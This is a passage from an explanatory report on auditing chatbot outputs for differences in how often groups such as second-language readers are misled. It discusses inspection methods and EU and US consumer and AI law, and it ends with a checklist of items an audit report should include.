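Only the game team's fixes were tested with users. 69 people without AI training used either the old version or the new one. Those with the new version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and the gap between women and men narrowed. Users of the new version were not significantly better at predicting the AI's next move.

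In the first five sessions with the original method, no team considered that Abi might doubt the AI, an omission that also matters for an audit. A later version made teams consider both a user who believes the output and one who doesn't, and this uncovered further problems. "The assumption is that you believe me," said one member of the frost team, which realised that its tool offered a doubtful user nothing to do.

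Inspection and DIF work well together. Reviewers could read the 1,000 logged replies from the viewpoint of an imagined second-language tenant and ask what that person would conclude and do after each one. GenderMag's five traits don't include language, but teams can add it to the character's background. An inspection can also find faults in charts and buttons, and no study participant has to read a false output. It can't show how many people a fault misleads or whether the group that reviewers worry about is the one affected, which requires testing with real readers.

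### Legal tests that look at a particular group

Some laws require courts or regulators to consider how a practice affects a particular group. None of the three laws described here requires a DIF analysis, and a plain misled rate is often more directly relevant to them.

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is the most detailed, and it remains in force as of December 2026. The European Commission lists the latest amendments as applying since 27 September 2026. The directive prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. That benchmark would suit a chatbot that a company markets to newly arrived immigrants.

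A separate rule covers vulnerable people whom the trader didn't target. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. Ondrejová, in *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer under Directive 2005/29/EC*, says a case must meet all of these conditions. The word "only" makes evidence from DIF harder to use. The lease reply misled half of the second-language readers, but also more than a quarter of the first-language readers, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

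Language is not on that list either, although the idea of vulnerability has broadened. The law firm Wiggin (2022) notes that the Commission described vulnerability as "dynamic and situational" in its December 2021 guidance. Linguistic factors are, however, part of the ordinary benchmark of the average consumer.

Survey results can't settle such a case, because "the average consumer test is not a statistical test", according to the preamble, and courts have to judge the typical reaction for themselves. A misled rate of 50% would still be useful evidence. An odds ratio among people with equal unassisted scores is less relevant, because the average member of the group has whatever lack of knowledge is typical of it. DIF and a rewriting experiment could help show what caused the harm.

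Audit results could also affect whether the harm was foreseeable, because a company whose audit flagged an output will struggle to argue later that it couldn't have known. This might discourage companies from running audits, unless regulators give them credit for acting on the results.

The directive covers misleading answers only when they bear on a decision about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or using a contractual right connected with it. The European Union now defines products to include digital services and content. A letting agency whose chatbot misinforms tenants about ending their leases could well be covered. A general-purpose chatbot that gives the same misinformation is a less clear case, because the lease is not the AI company's product.

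The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a directly applicable regulation. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described it the next day. The proposal would extend the sources of vulnerability to any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can arise from personal circumstances. Second-language readers may still not qualify, because a person with sound judgement may not know what "barring" means.

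American law is easier to connect with audit figures. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers can be enough, so the percentage misled is relevant. When a practice targets a particular group, the Commission takes the perspective of a reasonable member of that group, but many products aren't aimed at second-language readers in particular.

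The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a higher threshold. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if they also distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply to a system that has a harmful effect without a harmful aim, but a confusing sentence by itself is unlikely to count as exploitation.

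The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether their systems are likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and an audit could supply evidence for that assessment. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so an auditor should check the current timetable.

### What an audit should report

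For tests of people using unreliable AI, Liu recommends reporting the baseline, exactly how the AI's quality changed, and how well people did when its advice was right. An audit of group differences needs these details and several others.

- **System:** the product, the model version, its settings and the dates of the study.
- **Sampling:** how the auditor drew outputs from the logs, how many were random, and how reviewers labelled them.
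- **Materials:** the full text of every tested output, its correct version and its question, with the response that counts as misled.
- **People:** how the study defined and recruited each group, and how many in each started, finished, skipped questions or were excluded.
- **Matching:** the unassisted questions, their reliability in each group, the overlap in scores, and results with a second matching variable.
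- **Plain comparison:** the percentage misled in each group and condition, with the raw gap.
- **DIF:** the matched gap in percentage points, the odds ratio and the excess DIF, each with its interval.
- **Other responses:** errors that don't follow the output, and answers after correct outputs.
- **Reliability of the result:** the smallest difference the study had 80% power to detect, the number of tests, any correction for them, and the negative control.
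- **Exposure and severity:** how many people in each group see the output each month, and what a false belief could cost them.
- **Action:** the rules written before the study, any departure from them, what the company changed, and the results of testing the change.
- **Ethics and privacy:** what participants knew beforehand, how many in each group still held a false belief after debriefing, and who keeps the personal data for how long.
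- **Expiry:** which changes to the model or product would make the results out of date.
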